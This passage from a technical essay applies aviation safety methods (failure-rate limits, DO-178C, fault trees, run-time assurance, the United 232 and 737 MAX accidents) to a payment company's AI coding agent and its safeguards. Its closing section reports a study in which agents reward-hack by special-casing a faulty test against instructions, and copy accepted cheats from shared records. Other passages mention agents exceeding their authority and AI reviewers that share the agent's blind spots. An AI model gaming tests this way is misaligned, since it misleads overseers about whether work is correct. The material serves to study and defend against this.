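The company can then copy the Concorde reasoning. Suppose it would tolerate one permanent loss of customers' money in 100 years from all causes. It allows a tenth of that risk to come from changes the agent writes, and it assumes such a change could cause the loss in ten different ways. Each way may occur at most once in 10,000 years. At 10,000 changes a year, the limit is one in 100 million changes, or 10⁻⁸ per change. This limit applies to the agent and its safeguards together, so the agent itself may be far less reliable. All the inputs are guesses, and a tenfold mistake in any of them changes the result tenfold, so the company should write them down where somebody can challenge them.

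The developer of a base model faces a harder version of the problem because the model has so many users. If a model answers a billion requests a day and causes a disaster once in a billion requests, it causes one disaster a day on average. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argue that minor risks may become intolerable when AI replicates them on a vast scale.

### Harms that are spread out or have no ceiling

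The FAA's most severe class of failure starts at two deaths and has no upper limit. In practice, the number of people an aircraft can hold sets a rough limit. AI systems may have no such limit, and they can also cause a great deal of harm in total through many harms that are each too small for anyone to notice.

Suppose a faulty change rounds every payment up by one cent. Each customer loses almost nothing and nobody complains, but after 50 million payments the company has overcharged its customers by $500,000. The company should therefore classify a failure by the total harm likely to build up before somebody notices, which is the harm per hour multiplied by the hours until detection. Severity then depends partly on how quickly failures are detected, and the same rounding mistake is minor if an audit catches it overnight.

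Financial losses can be added up, but other harms are harder to combine. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how to compare widespread distress from conversations with a chatbot with the pollution and injuries from an AI-controlled chemical plant. They treat this as a value judgement for society, which engineers can inform but not make. People also weigh deaths differently depending on the cause. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgement that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than deaths in accidents that human drivers cause. They also separate harms that people can recover from, such as a wrong refund, from irreversible ones, such as the release of secret information. The payment company might reasonably rate leaked card numbers as worse than a larger financial loss that it can repay.

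If harm has no upper limit, rarer failures can also contribute more to the expected loss than common ones. Suppose a failure that costs $1,000 has a probability of 1 in 100, one that costs $10,000 has a probability of 1 in 200, and one that costs $100,000 has a probability of 1 in 400. These contribute $10, $50 and $250 to the expected loss. If the pattern continues, each rarer failure adds five times as much as the one before, so a list of severity levels that stops at "catastrophic" cannot capture the risk.

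The practical remedy is to limit the possible loss by design. If conventional software caps payouts at $50,000 an hour and somebody will catch the problem within two hours, the loss cannot exceed $100,000, and the company can assign it a severity class. Nobody can build a similar cap for a base model that anyone can ask for anything. For the worst things such a model might help people do, setting a severity class and a tolerated rate would mostly be a political decision about how much risk to accept.

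### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

Whatever unit the limit uses, someone has to show that the system meets it. The obvious way is to run the system many times and count the failures. The best possible result is zero failures.

Suppose each trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that such a record leaves plausible, statisticians commonly ask which value would produce it only 5% of the time:

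(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n trials produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 3/n. If the true probability were higher than that, a test of this length would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For the 300 changes, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. Showing that a system meets the FAA's limit, with each hour treated as one trial, would take 3 billion hours without a failure.

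| Claimed limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One copy running without a break | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A single failure along the way raises the requirement for the last row to about 4.7 billion hours.

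Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion for flight software. They calculated that if a system is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, ten copies on test would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before the first failure. They also examined a popular shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug they find, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. They applied it to six programs from an earlier experiment and assumed that the trend would continue perfectly. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the required failure rate would still take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

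The shortcut fails because bugs that cause frequent failures are found early, and the remaining bugs cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also note that a repair can introduce a worse fault, so a cautious engineer cannot add the hours before a repair to the hours after it.

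They also point out that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will last another t hours is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand. An observer who is confident after such a test that the program will run for a million hours must already have believed something close to that for other reasons.

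Software that acts only when given a task is easier to test than flight control software. Butler and Finelli found that if a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their limit would take about 16 months. The payment agent is similar, because the company can run thousands of copies at once on a test system. Showing that the agent fails on no more than one in a million changes would take 3 million failure-free changes, so whether this is practical depends on the cost of computing.

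Checking the results is harder. If an engineer spends ten minutes on each change, 3 million changes take about 250 working years. If automatic tests do the checking, the company learns only that the tests found nothing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and came to the same conclusion. Cheaper computers had made far longer tests possible, and the main doubt was now whether engineers could trust the equipment that ran the tests and judged the answers.

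### The bound covers only the inputs tested

The formula assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose the agent makes 3,000 test changes without a failure, which gives a bound of 0.1%. None of the tests involve a new currency, but 1% of real requests do, and the agent gets half of those wrong. Its real failure rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the bound.

Littlewood and Strigini insist that reliability is a property of a program in a particular setting. The same operating system may be dependable at one site and not at another. In 1993 they knew of no way to convert a result from one setting to another. Companies attempt this conversion when they quote an AI model's score on a public test to support using the model in their own business. Pan and colleagues therefore treat a reliability claim as incomplete unless it defines failure, states the operating envelope (the users, inputs,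 tools and conditions that the claim covers) and gives the evidence.

The tests also need to be independent. If the company makes its 3,000 tests by rewording 30 requests a hundred times each, they may be worth little more than 30 tests, which would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to 3/30, or 10%. Asking each question only once is also a mistake, because a language model may answer the same request correctly today and wrongly tomorrow. A conventional program normally gives the same answer to the same input, so its failures look random only because the inputs vary. To test a language model, the company has to both vary the requests and repeat them.

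An attacker will choose the inputs that the tests left out. Even without an attacker, a new base model resets the count of 3 million changes to zero, unless the company can argue that the new version is no worse than the old one.

### How aviation approves software without a failure rate

Airliners have nevertheless flown with critical software for decades. Aviation avoids the problem by relying on development assurance instead of a software failure rate. Development assurance is planned checking that gets stricter with the severity of a possible failure.

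The main standard for software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It defines five levels, and the last column of this table shows how thoroughly the tests must exercise the program at each level.

| Level | Worst condition the software could cause | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within a decision, shown to change the outcome by itself |
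| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | Nothing beyond the requirements |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | Nothing |

The objectives connect the purpose of the software to each line of code through a series of steps. For example, the payment company could apply them to the rule that it must never pay the same refund twice. The team would first write a requirement that the software reject any refund number it has already paid. A more detailed requirement would state where the program looks up the number and what it does if it finds a match. A programmer would then write a few lines of code to meet this requirement, and a colleague would check the code against it.

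The team then traces the chain in both directions to find requirements that no code implements and code that no requirement calls for. Such code means either that a requirement was forgotten or that the code should not be there. Testers write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests reach. The team has to find out why any remaining parts were not reached. At levels A and B, people other than the programmer must carry out many of these checks.

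None of this produces a probability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard, which offers no guidance on methods that predict reliability from development records because those available "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini objected to the whole arrangement. In their paraphrase, which some people called a caricature, the authorities require a very low failure probability, admit that nobody can prove it, and accept an insufficient method instead. In 2011 they added that the industry had still collected little hard evidence on how well the recommended practices work.

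Software verification practices in modern airliners seem to work, given their clean accident record, but people know this mainly from the hours that aircraft have since flown, and that experience covers software that engineers wrote and traced line by line. Even so, Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, describes expensive analyses as "so often wrong" when they claim that accidents are sufficiently improbable, and he does not blame dishonesty.

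### Where a learned model breaks the chain

Suppose the company wants to give the reviewer model the same treatment, because a bad change that slips past it could be catastrophic. The chain breaks at several points:

- **Writing the requirements.** The team can state the aim, which is to reject changes that would pay out more than the company owes. It cannot write down a complete rule for recognising such changes. If it could, it would not need a learned model. The training examples take over part of the job, and whatever they leave out is missing from the specification.
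- **Dividing them up.** A programmer splits a rule into smaller rules and gives each to a piece of code. Nobody assigns tasks to a model's weights.
- **Tracing.** A colleague can point to a line of code and ask which requirement it serves. The question has no useful answer for a single weight. An unwanted behaviour can therefore sit in the model without leaving anything like an unexplained line of code.
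- **Measuring the tests.** One request runs almost every line of the program that executes the network. The tests reach full coverage at once, and this tells the team nothing about the requests it has not tried.
- **Making a repair.** A programmer can change one line and recheck the parts that depend on it. Retraining can shift weights throughout the model, so a repair for refunds may spoil the handling of currencies.

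The European Union Aviation Safety Agency acknowledges the problem in milder terms in a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific (EASA, 2026). It says that a learned system's behaviour may be difficult to describe fully through the step-by-step "flow-down of requirements" used in conventional development, and that this behaviour is inseparable from the data and the learning process.

A less obvious loss is the evidence that careful development provides. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that finding and removing bugs supports the claim that a program has no faults left, and so will never fail, rather than the claim that it fails only once in a billion hours. The claim of no faults can be credible for a few hundred lines of well-checked code, but hardly anyone would make it for a large learned model, which everybody expects to be wrong sometimes. Testing then has to show how often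 the model is wrong, with the limits described above.

The payment company has an advantage because its agent, though a learned model, produces ordinary code that people can trace and test. EASA would let aviation companies treat AI tools on a similar basis. A tool may not need approval if somebody fully and independently verifies everything it produces, but if people rely on its output without that check, they have to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The payment company could therefore concentrate on checking the code rather than the agent. The reviewer model would not count as that check because it is not independent of the agent, and neither would an approver who reads only the reviewer's verdict.

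### What aviation regulators have decided so far

EASA has gone furthest in writing rules for machine learning. It sorts AI systems into levels by how much they leave to people. A level 0 system gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision, and a level 1 system assists a person. A level 2 system acts under human oversight, and a level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention in real time. The payment agent is roughly at level 2 and would move to level 3 if the company removed the approver.

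| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | EASA publishes its AI Roadmap 2.0 |
| March 2024 | EASA's guidance extends to level 2 |
| July 2024 | The FAA publishes its own roadmap for AI safety assurance |
| 10 November 2025 | EASA proposes its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI |
| March 2026 | Comments on that proposal close |
| 3 June 2026 | EASA issues draft guidance on level 3 and on reinforcement learning |
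| 12 August 2026 | Comments on the draft guidance are due |

EASA's November 2025 proposal sets only general standards, covering assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The proposal also ties aviation to the EU's AI Act, and EASA expects it to maintain the present level of safety. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the standards to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, by 10 September 2026, EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments on the first proposal.

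The June 2026 draft is further from being law, since it is guidance that later rules may draw on. EASA (2026) notes that level 3 makes possible operations where the person is far away or absent. The products closest to use are more modest. For example, one of ten finalists in a competition EASA held in September 2026 helps pilots compare their options during a flight, and its maker stresses that the pilot still decides.

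EASA's method for learned models, *learning assurance*, keeps disciplined development but shifts much of the discipline to the data. Developers state the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, test how the model handles inputs outside its training set, and monitor it in service. This would catch the missing currencies in the earlier example. But it does not restore the link between a requirement and the part of the system that meets it, so it probably supports weaker claims than DO-178C does for the same effort.

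Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports a stricter view from the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots. The association considers "black box" systems unsuitable when nobody can understand or follow how they reach decisions. Taken literally, that would exclude most large neural networks. EASA instead asks for as much explanation as the use requires, which could allow a neural network if a simpler system can check its output.

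The FAA's 2024 roadmap, a non-binding plan, distinguishes models that stop learning before they enter service from models that keep learning, and it favours gaining experience with lower-risk uses first. Models that keep learning after approval are plainly the harder case. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have also worked on a joint standard for developing machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues said the guidance then in preparation offered candidate objectives for the development process but little on how to arrange a system so that an untrusted part cannot do harm. They also found no generally accepted way to determine the failure rate of a learned component.

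### Run-time assurance

Fenn and colleagues therefore look at how the whole system is arranged. In *run-time assurance*, a learned function performs the task while a simple monitor checks it. When the system approaches a limit, the monitor switches control to a simple backup. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup to a high standard, so they don't need to trust the learned function as much.

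Suppose a learned controller flies a survey drone that must never descend below 100 metres. The drone physically cannot sink faster than 10 metres per second. The monitor is a short program that reads the height once a second, so the drone may lose up to 10 metres between readings. The backup is a conventional autopilot that takes five seconds to bring the fastest descent steadily to a stop, during which the drone loses another 25 metres. The monitor must therefore hand control to the backup when it reads 100 + 10 + 25 = 135 metres or less. The calculation holds whatever the learned controller does, because it depends only on the drone's physical limits and the properties of two simple programs.

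Existing aviation guidelines already allow this kind of split. Fenn and colleagues explain that a typical design might put the monitor at level A and the complex function at level C. A backup usually has the less demanding level, but when the function is learned, they suggest putting the backup at A and the learned function at C. The learned model then faces less demanding requirements, but level C still has 62 objectives, including traceable requirements, and there is no agreed way to meet them with a neural network.

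The scheme has other conditions. The monitor and the learned function must not depend on the same faulty altimeter, and somebody has to check that the monitor still works, because a failed monitor gives no warning. The system must also be able to operate without the learned function for a while, since a cautious monitor will sometimes interrupt it unnecessarily. Fenn and colleagues warn that simple range checks may not be enough. A learned function may perform badly in some conditions while every reading looks normal. Engineers can add checks for those conditions, but each one makes the monitor, which was trusted for its simplicity, more complex and harder to verify.

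### Why it suits flight better than language

Run-time assurance is well suited to flight because a few measurements separate safe flight from unsafe flight. Height, speed and angle have agreed limits, physics determines how fast they can change, and flying straight and level is usually a safe fallback. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same advantage in other fields, where a few measurements are enough without a full account of what is happening inside. A vet can follow an animal's health from its temperature, pulse and breathing, and operators can protect a nuclear reactor by measuring flow, temperature and pressure.

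An open-ended language task has no such instruments. Whether a paragraph of medical advice is dangerous depends on what it means, who reads it and what they do next. A simple program that searches for forbidden words will miss harmful advice in polite language and block harmless advice that mentions a poison. A monitor that evaluates meaning has to be another learned model, which also lacks a traceable specification. Refusing to answer is a simple backup, but it may be the wrong response for somebody who needs to know whether to call an ambulance.

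Many agents, however, do a few measurable things alongside open-ended ones, and the company can guard the measurable ones. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards where producing a result is hard but checking it is easy. The payment company cannot write a simple program to check whether code is good, but it can write one that compares each refund with the original charge in the bank's records and stops any refund that is larger. In the accident with dollars and cents, where the software paid $2,000 to a customer owed $20, this guard would have stopped the payment unless the original purchase had cost at least $2,000. It would have worked without any information about the agent, the two changes or the mistake.

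The choice of backup needs as much care as the check. Automatically restoring the previous version of the software would have made that accident worse. Holding the refund until an employee has looked at it is safe with either version, but it delays customers. If the guard held every payment for a day, that would count as a major failure on the company's own scale. The guard also protects only against overpayment. It would miss a change by the agent that copies card numbers into a public log, because every refund could still be correct.

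## Finding single points of failure and shared causes

The payment company depends on the reviewer, the tests, the gate and the approver to stop a change that would publish customers' card numbers. It needs to know whether one event could defeat all four. Aviation engineers answer this kind of question by first drawing a fault tree to find any single event that could cause a catastrophe, then looking for reasons why events that seem separate might happen together.

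### From a fault tree to a list of combinations

The tree starts from the failure condition "card numbers become public", which the company rates as catastrophic because nobody can make the numbers secret again. Working downward, the team finds six events that matter:

- **P**: the agent pastes real card numbers into a public bug report.
- **W**: the agent writes a change that copies card numbers into a public log.
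- **G**: the gate releases a change without waiting for the verdicts.
- **R**: the reviewer model passes the bad change.
- **T**: the automatic tests miss it.
- **H**: the human approver agrees to it.

P is possible because the agent can read real customer records while it investigates errors, and can report bugs to the makers of open-source software on a public website. In symbols, the tree is:

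leak = P or (W and (G or (R and T and H)))

Multiplying out the brackets gives

leak = P or (W and G) or (W and R and T and H)

The minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations that cause the leak, are therefore {P}, {W, G} and {W, R, T, H}. {W, G, H} also causes the leak, but it is not minimal because W and G cause it without H.

Under the fail-safe rule, {P} is a design defect, however rarely the agent would do it. The company could give the agent invented customer records or stop it from posting in public.

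The larger sets are acceptable only if the company can show that their events are independent. The events in {W, G}, for example, are not independent if the gate's settings sit in the same code repository that the agent edits, because one bad change could both publish the card numbers and switch off the approval requirement. That change would be a single point of failure, so the company should move the settings to a place where the agent cannot write.

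Engineers also add up the probabilities of the sets to check the total against the limit. A worked example from the FAA has seven minimal cut sets, six with two events and one with three. Their total probability is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight of two and a half hours, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. This is just under the limit for a catastrophe, though the example breaks separate limits on hidden failures. One pair contributes almost half of the total, so engineers would examine that pair first. Each set's probability is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its events, which is correct only if the events are independent.

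### Three searches for shared causes

The FAA divides the check on independence into three analyses, which differ in where the engineers start.

In a *zonal safety analysis*, engineers go through the aircraft region by region and consider which parts sit close together. A leaking pipe may be harmless in itself but dangerous above a bundle of wires. The engineers also consider what a mechanic working in each region could damage by mistake.

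A *particular risk analysis* starts from an event outside the systems, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre, lightning or a fire. Engineers then trace everything the event could damage, either at the same time or in sequence.

In a *common mode analysis*, engineers return to the events joined by "and" in the fault tree and look for a single mistake in specification, design, manufacture, installation or maintenance that could cause several of them.

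Each analysis has a counterpart for the payment agent:

| Analysis | Where the payment company would start | What it might find |
|---|---|---|
| Zonal | A server, account or code repository that several parts share | The reviewer and the tests run on one server. When the disk fills up, both work from a cut-off copy of the change |
| Particular risk | An outside event, such as an outage, a stolen password or an unannounced update to a model | During an outage, the agent and the reviewer both fall back on the same weaker model |
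| Common mode | Safeguards that must not all miss the same bad change | Staff wrote the tests and the reviewer's instructions from one specification, which did not mention that the log is public |

Zonal analysis has the weakest counterpart of the three. A drawing of an aircraft shows which pipes run side by side, but a company may not know that two of its suppliers rent computers in the same data centre. It has to ask the suppliers, and ask again when contracts change.

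Safeguards can also be shared causes of failure. The FAA's list of possible sources includes devices that protect against overheating by disconnecting several components together. If the payment company sets a monthly spending limit on AI models and reaches it on the 28th, the reviewer stops giving verdicts. This is safe as long as the gate holds every change without a verdict, but it is dangerous if an engineer has set the gate to let those changes through.

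### United 232: three systems in one tail

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 had three separate hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Flying*, published just after the accident described here, the director of a private aviation safety institute said that design engineers expected to lose all three about once in 300 years.

On 19 July 1989, United Airlines Flight 232 lost all three hydraulic systems shortly after a heavy metal disk at the front of its tail engine broke apart. Fragments cut the pipes of two systems in the tail, and the burst tore away parts of the third, whose pumps ran off that engine. The pilots steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines and reached Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft crashed on landing. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas D-10* reports that 111 of the 296 people on board died. It describes the three systems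 as functionally isolated but physically close together, which made them a zonal hazard.

According to the NTSB's accident report, published online by the FAA (2022), the manufacturer, the airline and the FAA trusted the separation so much that they considered a total loss of hydraulic control too remote for pilots to need a procedure for it. But from 1976 to 1983, the industry recorded 203 relevant cases in which parts broke out of an engine, and about one in eight did significant or severe damage to the aircraft. Only five involved fan disks or pieces of them, so this accident was unusual. Even so, the chance that one burst would reach all three hydraulic systems could not be estimated from the chance that three healthy systems would fail independently on the same flight.

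A fourth hydraulic system might not have helped United 232. Four years earlier, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 had lost all four of its systems when a bulkhead burst near the tail, where their pipes came together. After United 232, the NTSB saw no inherent safety advantage in adding more hydraulic systems and recommended research into backup controls with a different source of power. The remedy on the DC-10 was a valve that cuts off one system ahead of the tail, so that damage to the tail cannot drain it. Simulator and flight tests showed this left the pilots limited but acceptable control.

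Engineers had also relied on inspections to keep the disk from bursting. Inspectors examined it six times, but at the last inspection, 760 flights before the accident, they missed a crack about half an inch long. The NTSB noted that such inspectors usually worked alone with little supervision, and it wanted a second person to check critical parts. That would help only if the second person examined the part and not just the first inspector's signature, and the same applies to the payment company's approver.

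### The 737 MAX: one sensor and the pilots' response

On the 737 MAX, a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor could make MCAS push the nose down and also hinder the pilots who were supposed to correct it. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. The ban on catastrophic single failures therefore did not apply, and Boeing only had to show that the condition met the requirements for a major hazard.

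The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the rating depended on pilots recognising the movement and promptly countering it. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, as MCAS would. It did not simulate the false sensor reading that could activate MCAS.

On both accident flights, which together killed 346 people, a false reading activated MCAS. It also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The pilots had to make sense of these warnings while holding the nose up. On the Lion Air flight in October 2018, MCAS commanded the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. On the same aircraft's previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault and landed safely after switching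 off the electric control of the stabiliser. The three crews all responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

Boeing's assumptions were consistent with the FAA's guidance at the time, so the NTSB (2019) criticised the guidance itself in a letter to the FAA. In its 2024 circular, the FAA puts more weight on documenting how long pilots take to respond, and tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all.

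The payment company could repeat Boeing's mistake by testing its approver under unrealistically easy conditions. An engineer given one suspicious change on a quiet afternoon will probably find the leak. A realistic trial would include the reviewer's report that it found no problems, a page of passing tests, a dozen unrelated warnings and 30 other changes waiting for approval.

### How much dependence costs

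The effect of shared causes is easy to underestimate, so it helps to put numbers on {W, R, T, H}. These are invented for illustration. The agent writes a bad change once in a hundred attempts (0.01). The reviewer misses one bad change in ten (0.1), the tests miss two in ten (0.2) and the approver misses three in ten (0.3). If the safeguards fail independently, a change is bad and gets through with probability

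0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.00006, or 6 × 10⁻⁵

Now suppose the company measured the reviewer's score with mistakes that its staff had planted. The reviewer runs on the same base model as the agent and shares its blind spots, so it misses nine in ten of the agent's own mistakes. If the approver also trusts the reviewer's verdict, the approver misses nine in ten of the bad changes that the reviewer has passed.

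| Situation | Calculation | Probability per change | Bad releases in 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards independent | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 |
| Reviewer shares the agent's blind spot | 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.4 |
| Approver also relies on the reviewer | 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 | About 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 16 |

The last result is 27 times the first, even though each safeguard would still score the same if the company tested it separately on planted mistakes.

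The correct calculation uses *conditional* probabilities, in which each factor takes account of what has already gone wrong. With a vertical bar meaning "given", the formula is

P(W, R, T, H) = P(W) × P(R | W) × P(T | W, R) × P(H | W, R, T)

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to AI agents. All three layers must hold because each checks something different. One checks whether a plan follows policy, another whether the surroundings are suitable, and the third whether the movement is physically safe. The paper also uses a bound that is valid however the layers depend on one another. If each layer holds with probability 0.99, all three hold with probability at least 1 − (3 × 0.01) = 0.97.

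At the payment company, one working safeguard is enough to stop a bad change, so bad changes cannot get past all the safeguards more often than they get past the best one. If the tests miss two in ten of the agent's own bad changes, the worst possible result is 0.01 × 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻³. The result in the last row of the table is close to that. The company relies almost entirely on the tests, because the reviewer and the approver together stop only about a fifth of what the tests miss.

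An aviation engineer would also question whether to assign the approver an error rate at all. The FAA wants specialists to confirm that a warning really appears, that people will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time, rather than estimate how often people err. If the specialists cannot confirm this, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system. The payment company can at least check how much its result depends on its guess about the approver. If it gives the approver no credit, the last row becomes 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.8 × 10⁻³, which is hardly worse.

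The company should replace the invented figures by recording the agent's real mistakes and which safeguards missed each one. Separate totals for each safeguard would not show how often several safeguards miss the same mistake. Bad changes that every safeguard missed will enter the record only when somebody notices the damage, so the record will probably understate how often all the safeguards fail together. When engineers have too little data to measure how often safeguards fail together, they often assume that a fixed fraction of failures, the *beta factor*, comes from shared causes.

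### What AI safeguards have in common

AI systems have shared causes of failure that an aircraft's pumps and pipes do not. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes two. In *monoculture collapse*, agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. In *conformity bias*, agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently, so their agreement falsely looks like confirmation.

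The payment company could use this list when it checks its larger cut sets:

| Shared cause | How it could defeat several safeguards | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The agent and the reviewer misread the same refund rule | Build the reviewer on a different model |
| Training data | Models from two developers learned the same outdated security advice | Test both on the company's current rules |
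| Prompt | A template used for both models wrongly describes the log as private | Have different people write the two sets of instructions |
| Evidence source | The agent, the reviewer and the approver all read the same superseded policy | Make one check against an original record |
| Credentials | One key opens the code, the expected test answers and the gate's settings | Issue separate keys with narrow permissions |
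| Hosting provider | An outage removes the reviewer and the monitoring together | Hold all changes while a verdict is missing |
| Coordinating agent | An agent that hands out the work sends the reviewer a summary without the risky file | Let the reviewer fetch the whole change itself |

Among the possible shared causes of failure, the evidence is clearest for the base model. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, and conclude that engineers cannot simply multiply the reliabilities of such agents. Using different models should reduce these shared failures but will not remove them, since models from different developers also make some of the same mistakes.

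The source of a reviewer's evidence gets less attention but may matter as much. Pan and colleagues also describe a theoretical result about agents that pass work along a chain. If no new information enters along the way, an ideal single decision-maker with the same information can do at least as well as the chain, and distortions at the handovers can make the chain worse. For the payment company, a reviewer that rereads the agent's code and explanation adds less than one that runs the code and searches the output for card numbers, because running the code provides information that the agent did not supply.

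A coordinating agent can weaken every check beneath it, because it decides what the other agents see. In some hierarchies covered by the same survey of experiments, agents exceeded their authority more often as work passed through more levels, even though they completed more tasks. A company that measured only completed tasks would think the longer chain was better.

### One version everywhere

A spare pump helps partly because two pumps of the same design usually wear out at different times. But every copy of an AI model version has the same weights, and so the same blind spots, from the first day of use. If the agent mishandles a new kind of card, all its copies will tend to mishandle it at the same time.

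Aviation has the same problem with software. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down, injuring people on board. Airbus's analysis found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. On 28 November it called for urgent repairs to about 6,000 A320-family aircraft, more than half of those in service. Most only had to be switched back to an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours, but some needed new hardware.

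Only one aircraft had shown the fault, but thousands had the same weakness. The airlines could fix most of them quickly because an earlier version was available and known to work. The payment company should likewise keep the previous version of its base model ready and check from time to time that the rest of its system still runs with it. It may need its supplier's agreement, because a company that rents a model cannot keep a version the developer withdraws.

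Copies of an AI agent are more likely to fail simultaneously than aircraft in a fleet. Solar radiation disturbs individual computers more or less at random, so the whole A320 fleet was unlikely to pitch down together, but a confusing new rule from a card network would reach every copy of the payment agent at once. The company could reduce this exposure by upgrading the agent to a new model version some weeks before upgrading the reviewer, so that a new blind spot does not appear in both at once.

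### Cheating that spreads between agents

A careful review could find all of these shared causes before the system starts work. Agents can also become dependent on one another later, through what they read while working. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

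The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They were told not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents either submitted correct code and accepted the failed test, or reported the problem. Cheating agents wrote code that returned the expected wrong answer for that test's input.

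Working alone, 7% of the agents cheated. In teams, agents could open a file that showed their teammates' earlier code and labelled it "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Among those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

A rough calculation shows the effect on a team of four agents. If each agent cheated independently with probability 0.07, all four would cheat on about one task in 40,000 (0.07⁴). If the first agent cheats with probability 0.07, and each of the other three cheats with probability 0.94 after seeing its accepted work, all four cheat on about 6% of tasks (0.07 × 0.94³). Testing the agents individually would not reveal the second figure.

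Part of the effect came from the label. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied the cheat, perhaps because the record also showed them a method that worked. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected ones stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats there cheated too.

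Cheating also spread without labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheat in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

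Warnings worked much better before the cheat was accepted than after. In a team whose record did not label the cheat, 20% of warned agents cheated, compared with 82% when the record labelled it as accepted.

The habit of cheating did not always last. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, against 32% of a comparison group that had started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the comparison group's rate. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

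These rates may not apply to other models or tasks. The first 14 experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and every task had the same kind of flaw. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a company should test the models it uses. Most of the experiments began with a planted cheat, so they don't show how often a first cheat appears in ordinary work.

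Cheating could spread this way at the payment company, because its agents read code that the gate has already released. If a change that special-cases a test gets through, later agents may copy it, and each copy will weaken the tests, which were the company's strongest safeguard. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. The company could also start a fresh agent for each request and delete rejected cheats from shared files, although the study did not test deletion. When the company measures how often the agent cheats, it should let the agent see the real code history.

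## Using several models in place of one

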